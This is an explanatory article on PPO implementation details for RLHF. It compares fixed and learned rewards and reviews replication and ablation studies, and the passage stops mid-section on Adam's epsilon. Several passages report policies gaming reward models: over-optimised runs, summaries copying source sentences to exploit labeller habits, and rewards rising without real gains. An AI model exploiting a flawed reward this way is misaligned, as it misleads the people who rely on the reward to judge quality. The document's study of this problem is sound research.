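# PPO implementation details for RLHF: which ones carry over from fixed rewards to reward models trained on human comparisons

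## How PPO trains a language model, and how a given reward differs from a learned one

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of several responses is better. Many of the first RLHF systems used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general reinforcement-learning algorithm, for the last part of that training. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski et al., 2017) introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied it to language models. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) then used it to train models to summarise Reddit posts, and human judges preferred the models' summaries to those the posters had written.

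Implementing PPO takes dozens of choices beyond its one-line formula, such as how to rescale the reward, which weights the helper networks start from, and what to do with a response that never ends. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024) rebuilds the Reddit summarisation work in open code and lists more than twenty of these details. Many PPO implementation tricks come from experiments where the reward was given in advance and a rising reward counted as success. In RLHF the reward is a trained model, so a rising score is only indirect evidence that the responses got better. Whether a trick still works in RLHF depends on how PPO uses the reward and how a learned reward differs from a given one.

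### The three stages of RLHF

A pretrained language model is trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in ordinary text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the first stage of RLHF, continues that training on examples of the task. Stiennon and colleagues used Reddit posts with summaries written by the posters, and kept only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. The networks in the next two stages start from the SFT model's weights.

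The second stage produces the reward model, a network that gives a whole response one score. Labellers read a post and two candidate summaries and pick the better one. Stiennon and colleagues released a dataset of 64,832 of these choices. Comparisons are easier to get right than absolute scores, which Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistently. The researchers copy the SFT model, add a randomly initialised linear layer that outputs the score, and train the copy to predict which response the labeller chose.

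Scores turn into predicted choices through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests in which every contestant has a hidden strength. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the usual loss from it. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

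Equal scores mean a 50% chance. A gap of 1 means about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible, which amounts to minimising

$$\text{loss}(r)=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{-})\big)\Big],$$

where $y^{+}$ is the response the labeller chose, $y^{-}$ the one the labeller passed over, and the average runs over all the comparisons. (The labellers in the 2019 work picked the best of four, so the denominator there has four terms. The reasoning is the same.)

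In the third stage the language model is called the *policy*, the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that picks the next action, which here is one token. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model, and PPO changes its weights so that its responses earn higher scores. Another copy of the SFT model, the *reference model*, stays frozen so that the code can measure how far the policy has drifted from it.

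### One iteration of PPO

RLHF with PPO uses four networks. Training updates the policy and the value model (also called the critic), while the reward model and the reference model normally stay fixed. At each token of a response, the value model predicts the total reward still to come.

At the start of each iteration, the code draws a batch of prompts and the policy generates a response to each, token by token. Huang and colleagues used batches of 512 and a million responses in all, or roughly 2,000 iterations. The code stores the probability the policy assigned to each sampled token because the update uses these probabilities later.

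The reward model then gives each finished response a single score, so PPO cannot determine from the score alone which tokens raised or lowered it.

Next comes the charge for drift. The policy does not maximise the bare score. It maximises the penalised reward

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model and $\beta$ a coefficient that sets the size of the charge (0.05 in the open reproduction). Averaged over the policy's own samples, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and this gives the term its name, the KL penalty. A language model's probability for a whole response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token.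 PPO code subtracts those terms one by one before it works out any credit, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, the policy-training chapter of his book, explains. For a response of $T$ tokens, the reward at token $t$ is

$$R_t=-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\;+\;\begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t=T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Every token therefore carries its own small charge or rebate, and the last one carries the score as well.

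The advantage of a token measures how much better it turned out than the value model predicted, and its sign decides whether the update makes the token more or less likely. PPO implementations usually estimate it with generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, worked out for simulated walking robots. Let $V_t$ be the prediction just before token $t$, with $V_{T+1}=0$ because nothing follows the end of the response. The error of a single prediction, and the advantage built from a run of such errors, are

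$$\delta_t=R_t+\gamma V_{t+1}-V_t,\qquad A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

A discount $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less, but RLHF code normally sets it to 1 because the whole response matters. The parameter $\lambda$ controls how much the estimate relies on the value model. At $\lambda=1$ the sum reduces to the reward that followed minus the prediction $V_t$. This estimate is unbiased however poor the value model is, but it is noisy because it includes the randomness of every later token. At $\lambda=0$ the estimate accounts for later rewards only through the next prediction, which reduces the noise but passes any error in the value model straight into the update. Huang and colleagues used $\lambda=0.95$.

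For example, suppose a three-token response has a score of 1, $\beta$ is 0.05, and the policy's log-probabilities minus the reference model's are 0.4, −0.2 and 0.6. The rewards are then −0.02, 0.01 and 0.97. If the value model predicted 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the prediction errors are 0.08, 0.31 and 0.07, and with $\lambda=0.95$ the advantages are about 0.44, 0.38 and 0.07. All three advantages are positive, so the update raises each token's probability.

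The policy update uses the *probability ratio*, the probability of a sampled token under the updated policy divided by its probability at the time of sampling:

$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

At the first gradient step the two policies are identical and every ratio is 1. Sampling from a large language model is expensive, so PPO reuses each batch for several steps (four passes in the open reproduction), and the ratios spread out as it does so. The objective to maximise is

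$$L=\mathbb{E}_t[\ell_t],\qquad \ell_t=\begin{cases}A_t\,\min(\rho_t,\,1+\varepsilon) & \text{if } A_t\ge 0\\ A_t\,\max(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon) & \text{if } A_t<0,\end{cases}$$

usually with $\varepsilon=0.2$. This limit on the ratio is known as the clip. Take a token that had probability 0.10 when the policy sampled it. If its advantage is positive, the objective rewards a higher probability up to 0.12 and is flat beyond that, so the token stops contributing to the gradient. If its advantage is negative, the flat part begins below 0.08. The clip has no effect in the other direction: a good token whose probability has slipped to 0.05 through changes elsewhere in the network still gets a full push back up.

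The clip and the KL penalty both restrain the policy, but relative to different references. The clip compares the policy with itself as it was at the start of the iteration, so the reference changes with every new batch. The KL penalty uses the SFT model as its reference throughout the run. Many small steps, each inside the clip range, can still carry the policy far from the SFT model.

Finally, the value model learns from the batch. Its loss is the squared error $(V_t-V_t^{\text{target}})^2$, where the target is commonly the old prediction plus the advantage, which gives a corrected estimate of the reward still to come. These targets include the KL penalties, so the value model learns to predict the penalised reward rather than the score alone. Huang and colleagues added this loss to the policy's with a weight of 0.1, so each gradient step updates both networks. The code then discards the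 batch and the policy samples a new one.

### Given rewards and learned rewards

The code passes in a text and gets back a number, and each PPO iteration runs the same way whether that number comes from a video game, a program that checks a sum, or a seven-billion-parameter network trained on people's opinions. This made it easy to move PPO code from robots to language, along with all the implementation habits its developers had picked up on the way.

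A *fixed-reward setup* is an experiment in which the reward is given or frozen and the experimenters judge success by that same reward. In the PPO paper, for example, Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks. They scored each run by the reward the policy was trained on, averaging the total per episode over the last 100 episodes and rescaling it so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With $\varepsilon=0.2$ the average score was 0.82. Without any clip or penalty it was −0.39, because one task went badly wrong. In current language-model work, the closest equivalent is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, say, whether the final answer to a maths problem is correct.

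A *learned-reward setup* takes its reward from a model trained on human comparisons and measures success separately, using human judges, another language model as judge, or a *gold reward* that the experimenters treat as the truth. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers compare models' summaries with reference summaries. The labellers preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size with supervised training only. Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to make the same kind of comparison.

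A learned reward, like a given one such as an Atari game's score, usually stays fixed while the policy trains. Researchers who collect more comparisons tend to update the reward model between runs. The 2019 work is the main exception, since some of its experiments retrained the reward model during the run. The two setups differ in where the reward came from and in what counts as success. If experimenters report only how high the policy scored on a frozen reward model, the setup is still a fixed-reward one, even though the reward model was fitted to human comparisons.

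Ziegler and colleagues trained language models with both kinds of reward. For the known reward, they trained a classifier on Amazon reviews and used its log odds that a text was positive. They then collected 5,000 human comparisons for the same task, continuing a passage from a book with positive sentiment, and trained a second policy on a reward model fitted to those comparisons. Labellers preferred the second policy to the classifier-trained one 77% of the time. The first policy had done well by the classifier's measure, but the classifier was a worse measure of what people meant by a positive continuation. In a hybrid experiment, the classifier replaced the human labellers in answering comparison queries. The reward model needed 20,000 to 60,000 of these answers before it could replace direct access to the classifier. Hybrid experiments are unusually informative because the fitted reward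 can be compared with the known reward it is meant to approximate.

An outside judge can also be wrong. Ziegler and colleagues warned against evaluating a policy with the same pool of labellers whose choices trained it, because training rewards the policy for exploiting their quirks. Labellers liked the output of their summarisation models, but the models had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, possibly because some labellers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

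When the reward is fixed, a change to the PPO implementation that makes the reward climb faster is an improvement by definition. With a learned reward, a faster climb can mean that responses are improving or that the policy is moving faster towards text that the reward model overrates. In the open reproduction, two of the smallest models ended with a higher penalised reward than their sister runs, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the references less than 20% of the time.

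### Five properties of a reward fitted to comparisons

A reward model fitted to comparisons has five properties that PPO code has to handle and that a given reward need not have.

Its zero point is arbitrary. Add any constant $c$ to every score and the pairwise loss stays exactly as it was:

$$\sigma\big([r(x,y^{+})+c]-[r(x,y^{-})+c]\big)=\sigma\big(r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{-})\big).$$

The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, since both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt. Training therefore doesn't favor a reward model whose typical score is 0 over one whose typical score is 5, and in practice the typical score varies widely. Huang and colleagues trained reward models from four random seeds at each of three sizes. Among the 2.8-billion-parameter models, the average validation score had a standard deviation of 2.4 across seeds, larger than the spread of scores within a typical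 one of those models (1.4). A given reward usually has a meaningful zero. For example, a wrong answer earns 0, or a classifier's log odds of 0 mean that a text is as likely to be positive as negative.

The reward's zero point does affect PPO, at least for a while. Subtracting 2 from the score of the three-token response above, with the value model's predictions unchanged, moves the advantages from 0.44, 0.38 and 0.07 to about −1.37, −1.52 and −1.93. The update now pushes down every token it would have pushed up, although the labellers' preferences have not changed. The value model will learn the offset in time, but a constant in the code, such as a fixed score for unfinished responses, will stay the same unless someone changes it.

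The scale varies between training runs too. This case is less clear-cut, because the loss does depend on scale: a gap of 2 is a more confident prediction than a gap of 1, and in principle the data decide how much confidence is right. But the fit is loose. The reward models in the open reproduction were right more often when the gap was larger, and still their stated confidence did not match their accuracy. The spread of their scores averaged 1.36 at one model size and 1.91 at another, and moved by 4% to 15% between seeds of the same size. That is much steadier than the zero point. It is enough to matter, though, because the KL penalty is in fixed units. Doubling every score gives

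$$2\,r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}=2\Big(r(x,y)-\frac{\beta}{2}\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big),$$

so a reward model with twice the spread has the same best policy as the original one with half the penalty. Someone who copies $\beta=0.05$ from another project has not copied the strength of the penalty unless the scores have the same spread. With a reward that a program computes, the scale is whatever the programmer wrote, and it is identical in every run.

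A standard reward model's linear layer can produce a number at every token, but the training loss uses only the number at the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, which ends the response. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the output was −4.87 at the first token, 0.24 at the closing question mark and 0.65 at the EOS token. They found that the outputs before the end were almost always negative in all their reward models. They consider the reward undefined for a response that breaks off before an EOS token. A program that looks for a correct answer can still grade an unfinished response, usually as wrong. Truncation isn't an issue in some fixed-reward tasks, such as the sentiment experiments of 2019, where every continuation was exactly 24 tokens long.

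A reward model's errors are substantial from the start, and they tend to grow as the policy moves away from the text the reward model was trained on. On held-out human choices, the open reproduction's reward models picked the preferred response 63%, 67% and 69% of the time, from the smallest model to the largest, where guessing gives 50%. That validation set covers a much wider range of source models than the training set (241 pairings against 47), and on one batch of it the smallest reward model did no better than chance. Some of the shortfall from perfect accuracy is noise in the labels, since even the researchers behind the original data agreed with each other only 73% of the time. PPO adds to the problem because it searches for high scores, which can come from mistakes in the reward model as well as from good responses. Both OpenAI papers give this as one reason for the KL penalty. The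 2019 retraining experiments also suggest that these errors matter. On Reddit summaries, labellers chose the policy whose reward model had kept learning from the policy's own samples 71% of the time, although this retraining made no difference on the simpler style tasks.

A given reward cannot be wrong in this sense, because it defines success. Without a KL penalty, training against the Amazon classifier would have led the policy to produce incoherent text, as Ziegler and colleagues expected, but that would still have been a good result by the standard of a fixed-reward experiment. The KL penalty in such an experiment can preserve fluency or variety, but it doesn't guard against a gap between the reward and the true objective, because the two are the same.

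Lastly, the reward model is a network, usually a language model of about the same shape as the policy, so its weights can be used to initialize the value model. Stiennon and colleagues did this, and so did the open reproduction. A network that can already tell a good summary from a bad one should learn more quickly to predict future reward. An Atari score or an answer checker has no weights to reuse. A classifier does, but they may not fit. The one in the sentiment experiments had 6 layers, for example, while the smallest policy had 12. The EOS property complicates starting from a reward model, because a value model has to make a prediction at every token, and at all positions but the last it starts with the reward model's mostly negative outputs, which no loss ever corrected.

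## The experiments behind the lists of tricks

Most PPO settings in RLHF code were copied from earlier programs. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues took the PPO2 program from OpenAI's Baselines library, written for games and simulated robots, changed a few settings and left the rest at their defaults. Others then rebuilt the 2019 code and published lists of the details they found. A detail can therefore be on a list because someone tested it, or only because it was part of a program that worked. To tell which, one has to look at the experiment behind the list to see what supplied the reward, how large the models were, how long the responses were, how often the researchers repeated each run, and what they counted as success.

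### Tricks inherited from games and robotics

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, compared PPO with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an older algorithm that strictly limits how far each update can move the policy. They studied "code-level optimizations", which are changes that papers mention only in passing or that appear only in the code. These changes accounted for most of PPO's gain in cumulative reward over TRPO, so they mattered more than the clipped objective that defines PPO. Both RLHF studies and replications cite this result as the reason to care about implementation details. But the agents were trained to increase cumulative reward, so the result concerns only how well PPO optimises the reward it is trained on.

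*What Matters for On-Policy Deep Actor-Critic Methods?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk et al., 2021) compares many implementation choices within one codebase. One finding, according to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou et al., 2023), is that the policy network's initialisation makes a large difference. This choice hardly arises in RLHF because the policy starts as a copy of the SFT model.

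Shengyi Huang and four co-authors compiled this kind of knowledge into a checklist, *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022). Huang later led two open replications of OpenAI's RLHF work, in 2023 and 2024. In the 2024 replication, Huang and colleagues cited all three of these works as precedent for whitening the advantages (rescaling them with the batch's mean and standard deviation), but reported no comparison of their own.

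### Matching a learning curve

The 2023 replication is a blog post, *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, in which Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra rebuilt OpenAI's 2019 code in PyTorch. They judged success by whether the new program's learning curves matched the original's. To get the original curves, they had to run OpenAI's code, which worked only on one type of eight-GPU machine that only Amazon rented out. Some of OpenAI's data had been lost or corrupted, so they substituted similar datasets. They also saved the original program's prompts, responses and rewards, along with its update statistics for the first two epochs, so that they could compare the two versions number by number. On the two style tasks, positive sentiment and vivid description, the curves were nearly identical.

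In the 2019 paper's style experiments, a fixed classifier supplied the reward only in a preliminary task, which Ziegler and colleagues call mock sentiment. That task used the Amazon-review classifier, a 124-million-parameter policy and five seeds. In the main sentiment and descriptiveness tasks, the reward model was trained on 5,000 to 20,000 human choices. The extra labels helped very little, since labellers comparing policies trained with 5,000 and 20,000 choices were within a few points of an even split.

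The main experiments used the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, which was not especially small for 2019, for both the policy and the reward model. The public code handles only the 124-million-parameter version, but the labels released with it compare text generated by the larger model. Anyone who runs the small version with those labels is training a reward model on text from one network and then applying it to text from another.

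The 2023 replication held the labels and the measure of success fixed. Its reward models learned from human choices (about 5,000 for descriptiveness), but the replication could succeed without any labeller preferring the resulting continuations. It therefore combined the reward from a learned-reward setup with the measure of success from a fixed-reward one. Because continuations were fixed at 24 tokens, the experiment also could not show much about a policy that drifts towards increasingly long answers.

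A matched curve shows that a set of details is sufficient to reproduce the old result with these models and data, but not that any one detail is necessary. Twenty details that can each be on or off allow about a million combinations, and a successful replication tests one. Matching also gives no reason to remove a mistake. Huang and colleagues suspected a bug in the original's shuffling, which used the same seed where they expected different ones, but a matched curve doesn't show whether the bug did any harm.

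Where a replication departs from the original and still succeeds, the evidence is stronger in one respect, because the part left out cannot have been necessary. The substitute datasets are one case. The 2024 replication offers another. OpenAI had searched for a good learning rate separately at each of the three training stages of the summarisation work. Huang and colleagues used a single rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ throughout and still recovered the pattern they were after, in which larger models had more accurate reward models and produced better summaries. (A pattern across model sizes is a looser target than a curve, and leaves more room for the code to differ.)

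Details that are enough to reproduce a result with one model or task may also not be enough with another. In the 2023 work, one optimiser setting made little difference with the smallest GPT-2 but a visible difference with the largest. Summarisation was even harder to reproduce. The reward went up, but the policies did not copy whole sentences as the 2019 policies had, and Huang and colleagues left the task out as slow and brittle. A single run took almost four days at about $31 an hour, or close to $3,000, which limited how much they could investigate the missing copying.

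### Changing one detail at a time

To find out whether a detail is needed, researchers run an *ablation*, in which they remove or replace one component and compare the result with the full program. Removing each of twenty details in turn, with four seeds each, takes 80 training runs, and testing changes in combination takes more.

The most systematic recent example is *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026), which examines why training with a value model so often becomes unstable. Qi, Zhou and Lee developed their recipe, BPCO, using a deliberately easy test. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and 1,460 maths problems it could already solve, and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A sound program should reach nearly 100% on these problems. If it doesn't, the optimisation must be the cause, because the model has the ability and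 the reward is exact. Each run lasted 1,500 iterations of 1,024 responses, or about 1.5 million responses.

They then changed the default code one component at a time, normally keeping each change before making the next. Each comparison therefore shows a change's effect only given the changes already in place, the first of which replaced PPO's clip with a different one. For several steps they also set $\lambda$ to 0.99 as a stress test, because that setting lets the value model's errors affect the policy update. A change that makes training work under those conditions may do little in a program that already trains stably. They don't report the number of seeds.

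An experiment with a known reward can have a ceiling, which makes it possible to see how much is left to gain. For BPCO the ceiling was 100% of the problems. Ziegler and colleagues could work one out for mock sentiment, where the policy that maximises the penalised reward has the form

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

They estimated the reward of this ideal policy by drawing many continuations from the reference model and weighting each one by $e^{r/\beta}$, which is practical as long as the ideal policy stays fairly close to the reference. After two million continuations, the length of their main runs, PPO's reward was still well below this estimate. Longer training closed most of the gap. The same calculation works for a frozen reward model, but it gives only the highest attainable score, so the best attainable summary remains unknown.

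This is the general difficulty with an ablation that is scored by its own reward. Let $r$ be the score the policy trains on and $g$ the outside measure of quality, in the same units. If $\Delta$ stands for the average with the trick minus the average without it, then

$$\Delta g=\Delta r+\Delta(g-r).$$

The ablation measures $\Delta r$. The last term is zero with a given reward, but with a learned one it can be negative and larger in magnitude than the gain. This kind of ablation is therefore evidence about optimisation, and it is evidence about quality only if the last term is known from another source.

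A held-out test can reveal overfitting to the training problems, but it usually won't reveal that a policy is exploiting a reward model if that model also scores the test. Qi and colleagues tracked accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition outside the training set, averaging over 32 sampled answers per problem. This caught runs that kept improving on the training problems while getting worse on new ones. The test used the same definition of success as training, a correct final answer. When a reward model defines success in both, a policy that has found a weakness in the model will usually exploit it on new prompts and score well there too.

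The later BPCO experiments are larger, and some are closer to RLHF. One used 40,300 maths problems and allowed responses of up to 24,000 tokens, a thousand times the length of the 2019 continuations. Another used 30-billion-parameter models. In a third, a frozen 4-billion-parameter language model graded open-ended answers against a written rubric for each prompt. This judge resembles a reward model, but the recipes were again compared by the judge's own scores. The setup also differs from RLHF because the recipe requires the reward's range in advance, which a reward model does not supply, and because there is no reward before the last token, so the value model's targets include no KL penalties. Qi and colleagues say their evidence covers only maths and rubric rewards.

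In the larger maths experiment, they also ran ablations in the other direction, undoing single changes in a recipe that already worked. One change that had clearly helped on the small set now brought only a modest gain. They thought this was probably because training had not yet converged, so the measured effect of a change can depend on how long training runs.

Zheng and colleagues ran their ablations with a learned reward and asked whether tricks from older reinforcement learning apply to language models. At least one trick that Engstrom and colleagues had credited, reward scaling, did not help them. The models had 7 billion parameters. The Chinese reward model used 39,000 pairs labelled by professional annotators, about 30,000 of them for training, and the English one used 160,000 pairs from a public dataset. They then ran PPO on 20,000 prompts that called for a helpful answer and 8,000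 that tested harmlessness.

Zheng and colleagues had seen the reward rise in a plain PPO run while people and GPT-4 saw no matching improvement, so they stopped using the reward as a guide. They instead compared tricks by response length, KL divergence from the SFT model, and perplexity, which measures how uncertain the policy is about the tokens of a response. These metrics can reveal that a run is going wrong, but two healthy runs may look alike on them and still differ in quality. Zheng and colleagues wrote that they found it hard to separate two models of similar ability. Most of the comparisons also used a random subset of the Chinese data and ended once a difference was visible, well before the policies reached their best performance.

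Removing one detail at a time can also mislead when two details have the same effect. Zheng and colleagues note that rescaling rewards and rescaling advantages should in theory have similar effects. If a program does both, removing either one may change nothing, and a reader of the two ablations would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

### Asking an outside judge

Human comparisons of the finished responses measure $g$ more directly, but they are slow and noisy. For each pair of policies, Ziegler and colleagues sampled continuations for 1,024 excerpts and took the majority view of three labellers. On the sentiment task, individual labellers agreed with the researchers only 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four options. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time.

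Variation between training runs is a bigger problem than the choice of excerpts. In the 2019 summarisation experiments, a policy trained with 60,000 labels beat one trained with 30,000 on only 40% of Reddit posts. If the two were equally good, sampling 1,024 posts would typically move that figure about 1.6 points from 50%, but it was 10 points away. More labels should not make a policy worse, so the most likely explanation is randomness between runs or uneven labelling. Ziegler and colleagues left error bars off their chart of the style results because they had no estimate of the variation between runs, which they believed was the largest source of error. Repeating every run and paying people to judge each copy was too expensive.

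Zheng and colleagues turned to outside judges at the end, after combining the tricks they liked best into a program called PPO-max. People and GPT-4 compared its output with the SFT model's. On English prompts that tested harmlessness, people preferred the PPO-max response 62% of the time and the SFT response 5%. For helpfulness, the figures were 44% and 30%. These are real gains in quality, but they are results for PPO-max as a whole and don't show how much each trick contributed. A comparison with the SFT model also can't show how much better PPO-max is than PPO with fewer tricks, and Zheng and colleagues say they focused more on stability than on final performance.

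The 2024 replication by Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as an inexpensive outside judge. They trained open language models from the Pythia family at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with four seeds at each size. They trained the reward models on 92,858 comparisons and limited summaries to 53 tokens. GPT-3.5 compared summaries presented in random order and picked the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's over the human-written reference nearly 80% of the time. Two of the four runs at the smallest size over-optimised badly, so a researcher who ran only one seed would have had an even chance of missing the problem.

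Using a language model as the judge adds uncertainty. When Huang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 pairs of summaries that their reward models had also scored, it agreed with the two larger reward models 73% and 77% of the time. It agreed with the smallest only about 40% of the time, which is below chance. PPO trained against that reward model was therefore optimizing for summaries the judge tended to reject, and we can't tell from the judgments alone how much of the fault lay with the reward model. GPT-3.5 also tended to choose longer summaries, but the experiment does not separate a bias towards length from longer summaries being better.

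Huang and colleagues' 2024 list has more than twenty details, but reward whitening was the only PPO trick they removed and restored. This small experiment is rare in combining a single changed detail, a reward model trained on human comparisons, and an outside judge. They still had to correct the result for length before they could interpret it. Other entries rest on precedent or inference. For instance, the fixed score of −1 for a response without an EOS token is their reconstruction of what Stiennon and colleagues probably did.

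The designs compare as follows.

| Study | Source of the reward | Models, responses and seeds | What counted as success | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom and colleagues | Given by the task | PPO and TRPO agents; no text | Cumulative reward | Ablation, own reward |
| Ziegler and colleagues, mock sentiment | Fixed Amazon-review classifier | 124M; 24 tokens; 5 seeds | Score from the same classifier | Comparison with a known optimum |
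| Ziegler and colleagues, style tasks | 5,000–20,000 human choices | 774M; 24 tokens; no estimate of variation between runs | Majority of 3 labellers | Outside judgement |
| Huang and colleagues, 2023 | Released human labels from 2019 | GPT-2 models of several sizes; 24 tokens; several seeds | Same learning curves as the original | Curve matching |
| Zheng and colleagues, single tricks | Human-labelled Chinese pairs | 7B; partial runs | Perplexity, length, KL divergence | Ablation, training diagnostics |
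| Zheng and colleagues, PPO-max | Human-labelled Chinese and English pairs | 7B; up to 2,048 tokens when judged | People and GPT-4 | Outside judgement of the package |
| Huang and colleagues, 2024 | 92,858 human comparisons | Pythia 1B, 2.8B, 6.9B; up to 53 tokens; 4 seeds | GPT-3.5 against human references | Trend matching, outside judgement, one PPO ablation |
| Qi and colleagues, small test | Correct or incorrect answer | 1.5B; 1,460 problems; no seed count | Training reward, with AIME 2025 as a check | Ablation, own reward |

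## Details that keep the probability ratio correct

PPO code computes the probability of every sampled token at least twice, once around the time the policy generates the response and again at each gradient step. The ratio of the two should measure how far the update has moved the policy. If the computations differ for any other reason, PPO treats the difference as a change in the policy. Clipping then zeroes the gradient for tokens whose probabilities have not changed, or fails to limit changes that it should. The KL penalty compares the policy's token probabilities with the reference model's, so the same errors affect it too.

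A quick test for part of this is to check the ratios before the first gradient step on a batch, when every one should be 1. In *Lecture 4*, the coding lecture of his RLHF course, Lambert points out that the ratios can move even within a single pass if the code updates on one part of the batch before it reaches the next. With a single pass and a single update, the clip never acts. He also lists a bug in which the code reuses the stored log-probabilities as the current ones. The ratio then stays near 1 for the whole run, without an error message.

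### Dropout, temperature and padding

Dropout switches off a random part of a network during each training pass to help prevent overfitting, so the same token gets a different probability each time. Suppose a token had probability 0.10 at sampling and another random mask gives it 0.13. The ratio is 1.3 before any learning has taken place, and if the advantage is positive, the clip removes the token from the update. Dropout also distorts the KL term, because the policy and the reference model give individual tokens different probabilities even while their weights are identical. In the 2024 replication, Huang and colleagues turned dropout off for this reason, and did the same in supervised fine-tuning and reward-model training for consistency. They did not measure how much dropout would hurt training, but the error in the ratio follows from its definition.

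The network outputs one number, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. The sampler divides the logits by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. The 2024 replication sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens even more likely. For example, if a vocabulary has two tokens with logits 2 and 0, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12 at temperature 1, and 0.95 and 0.05 at 0.7. If the code divides by the temperature when it samples but not when it computes the update, the rarer token starts with a ratio of about 2.2.

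Leaving the division out of both computations is harder to notice because the ratio still starts at 1, as it should. But both probabilities in the ratio come from a distribution that did not produce the text. The average log-difference from the reference model is also no longer an estimate of a KL divergence. When Huang and colleagues left out the division in an informal test for the 2023 replication, the KL rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

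Padding causes a similar error through position numbers. Prompts in a batch differ in length, so the code adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. GPT-2 takes each token's position as an input, and if the padding counts, the first real token of a short prompt may get position 5 instead of 0, which changes the model's predictions. Correct code numbers only the real tokens. In Hugging Face's transformers library, the generation function makes this correction itself, but a plain forward pass needs the positions from the caller. If the caller omits them, the program samples under one numbering and computes its ratios under another. Huang and colleagues noted that generation collapsed when they passed the positions to the generation function as well.

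Once positions and masks are correct, it hardly matters which side the padding is on. In the 2024 replication, moving it from right to left changed the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model's average score by about 0.0005, which is tiny compared with the spread of its scores.

### The epsilon in Adam

Adam, the usual optimiser for these models, gives each weight its own step size. It keeps a running average $m_t$ of the weight's gradient and a running average $v_t$ of the squared gradient, and divides $m_t$ by $\sqrt{v_t}$. A small constant $\varepsilon$ in the denominator prevents division by zero. Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so Adam corrects them with factors that depend on the step number $t$.

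OpenAI's 2019 code used TensorFlow and the 2023 replication used PyTorch. The two libraries put $\varepsilon$ in different places. With learning rate $\alpha$ and averaging rates $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ (unrelated to the KL coefficient), the updates to a weight $\theta$ are

$$\text{PyTorch:}\quad \theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\alpha\,\frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{\sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}$$

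$$\text{TensorFlow:}\quad \theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\alpha\,\frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{\sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon}$$

The formulas differ only in the last term of the denominator. With the common setting $\beta_2=0.999$, the factor $\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}$ is 0.03 at the first step, 0.31 at the hundredth and 0.80 at the thousandth. PyTorch's constant starts about 32 times smaller than TensorFlow's, which makes the denominator smaller and the step larger.

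How much larger PyTorch's step is depends on the gradient. At the first step, a gradient $g$ produces a step of size $\alpha|g|/(|g|+\varepsilon)$ in PyTorch and roughly $\alpha|g|/(|g|+32\varepsilon)$ in TensorFlow. With $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$ and a gradient of $10^{-2}$, the two steps are within about 3% of each other. At $10^{-4}$, PyTorch's step is nearly four times as large, and at $10^{-5}$ about sixteen times. PyTorch therefore moves weights with small gradients further than the original code would.

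Huang and colleagues measured the effect by training with PyTorch's Adam and with their own PyTorch version of TensorFlow's formula, using the same prompts, responses and rewards saved from OpenAI's program. They compared the policies after the first two epochs of updates.

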